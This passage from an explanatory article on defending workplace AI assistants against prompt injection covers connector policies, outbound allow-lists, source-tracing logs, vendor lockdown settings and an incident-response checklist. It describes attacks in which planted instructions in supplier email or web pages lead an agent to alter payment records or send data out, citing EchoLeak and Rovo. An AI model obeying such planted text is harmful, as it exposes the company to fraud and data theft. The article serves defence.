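A false amount is the hardest of these to eliminate. If the model returns $18,400.00 instead of $1,840.00, the field is still valid. The purchase order would reveal the error, but some bills, such as electricity bills, may not have one. The company could require a clerk to open the invoice whenever there is no purchase order or the amount is above a set limit.

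A criminal who takes over a supplier's mailbox would pass the first check and could then plant an instruction or simply send a forged invoice. The redesign still limits the damage, because the payment would go to the supplier's account on record.

### What only the organization can do

The builder can redesign her own workflow, but she can't see what colleagues have connected to its output. The company needs an inventory that lists each assistant's owner, trigger, sources, accounts, tools and outputs. Someone should use it to trace how outside text can pass from one assistant to the next. This work takes staff time and can delay new assistants.

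*Connector policies* control which services an assistant can use together. A company could prevent any assistant that reads outside email from also editing payment records. Simon Maxwell-Stewart of BeyondTrust told TechNadu that organizations using Copilot Studio often lack such policies, so any agent can combine any connectors. He also said that new environments, the separate spaces where employees build, rarely need approval. A strict policy will also block some useful combinations, so employees need a way to request exceptions.

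Administrators can limit sharing and forbid maker credentials, so that colleagues have to sign in with their own accounts. Some colleagues then lose answers they used to get through the builder's access. Event-triggered agents can't ask anyone to sign in. A dedicated account with few permissions is more practical for them than an employee's own account, but someone has to manage it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that valid credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there.

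An *outbound allow-list* specifies which email recipients and websites an assistant may contact. Meta suggests a similar limit for a hypothetical travel assistant, which can open web addresses returned by trusted sources but not ones it has written itself. Employees can't reach useful websites through the assistant until someone approves them. Administrators also have to test the list. An approved service may forward data elsewhere, as Microsoft Teams did in EchoLeak, and a setting that closes one route may leave another open, as Rovo's web-search setting did.

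Logs should record which sources an assistant read before each action and where each value came from. In the earlier example with two automations, the second log showed only a new row and a routine change. A more useful entry would be:

> I changed Hartwell Paper's account to one ending in 7731. The new account number came from row 318, which the supplier inbox filled from an attachment sent from an outside address.

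Such an entry would lead an investigator to the forged invoice. Maxwell-Stewart says that companies don't consistently turn on auditing of data access, which leaves them with little record of what an agent did. Detailed logs contain confidential information, so the company has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them.

### Settings that vendors provide

Some vendors have started to add limits of this kind. Salesforce, for example, requires confirmation by default for Agentforce's email actions. The drawback is that emails an agent prepares at night have to wait until morning.

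OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026 as an optional setting for people and organizations at high risk. As announced, it limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so ChatGPT can't send data out by requesting an address on an attacker's website. Users lose access to live pages and some other features. A company that builds workspace agents should check whether the setting covers them and the apps they use.

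OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode, which Willison calls "very smart." In this mode the agent works without the user's credentials, so a planted instruction on a web page can't use the accounts the user is signed in to. The agent can't do legitimate work in those accounts either.

### After a suspected attack

Companies should decide in advance who can shut down an assistant, because its builder may be on holiday or may have left. If someone suspects an attack, the company should take these steps:

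1. Switch off the assistant and any automation that uses its output. Clerks have to do the work by hand in the meantime.
2. Hold payments that depend on its summaries or recent changes to records. If money has already gone out, call the bank immediately.
3. Disconnect its accounts and replace any passwords or keys it could read. Turning off the trigger alone may leave stolen credentials usable.
4. Keep the suspicious email or document, the run history and the logs. Deleting the email could destroy the best evidence of what happened.
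5. Search for other runs that read the same material, including runs by other assistants.
6. Check memories, shared tables and company records for false entries, and correct them from a source the assistant couldn't change.
7. Determine what data may have left the company, and have the legal or privacy team decide whom to notify.
8. Remove the access that made the damage possible, then test the assistant with invented data before switching it on again.
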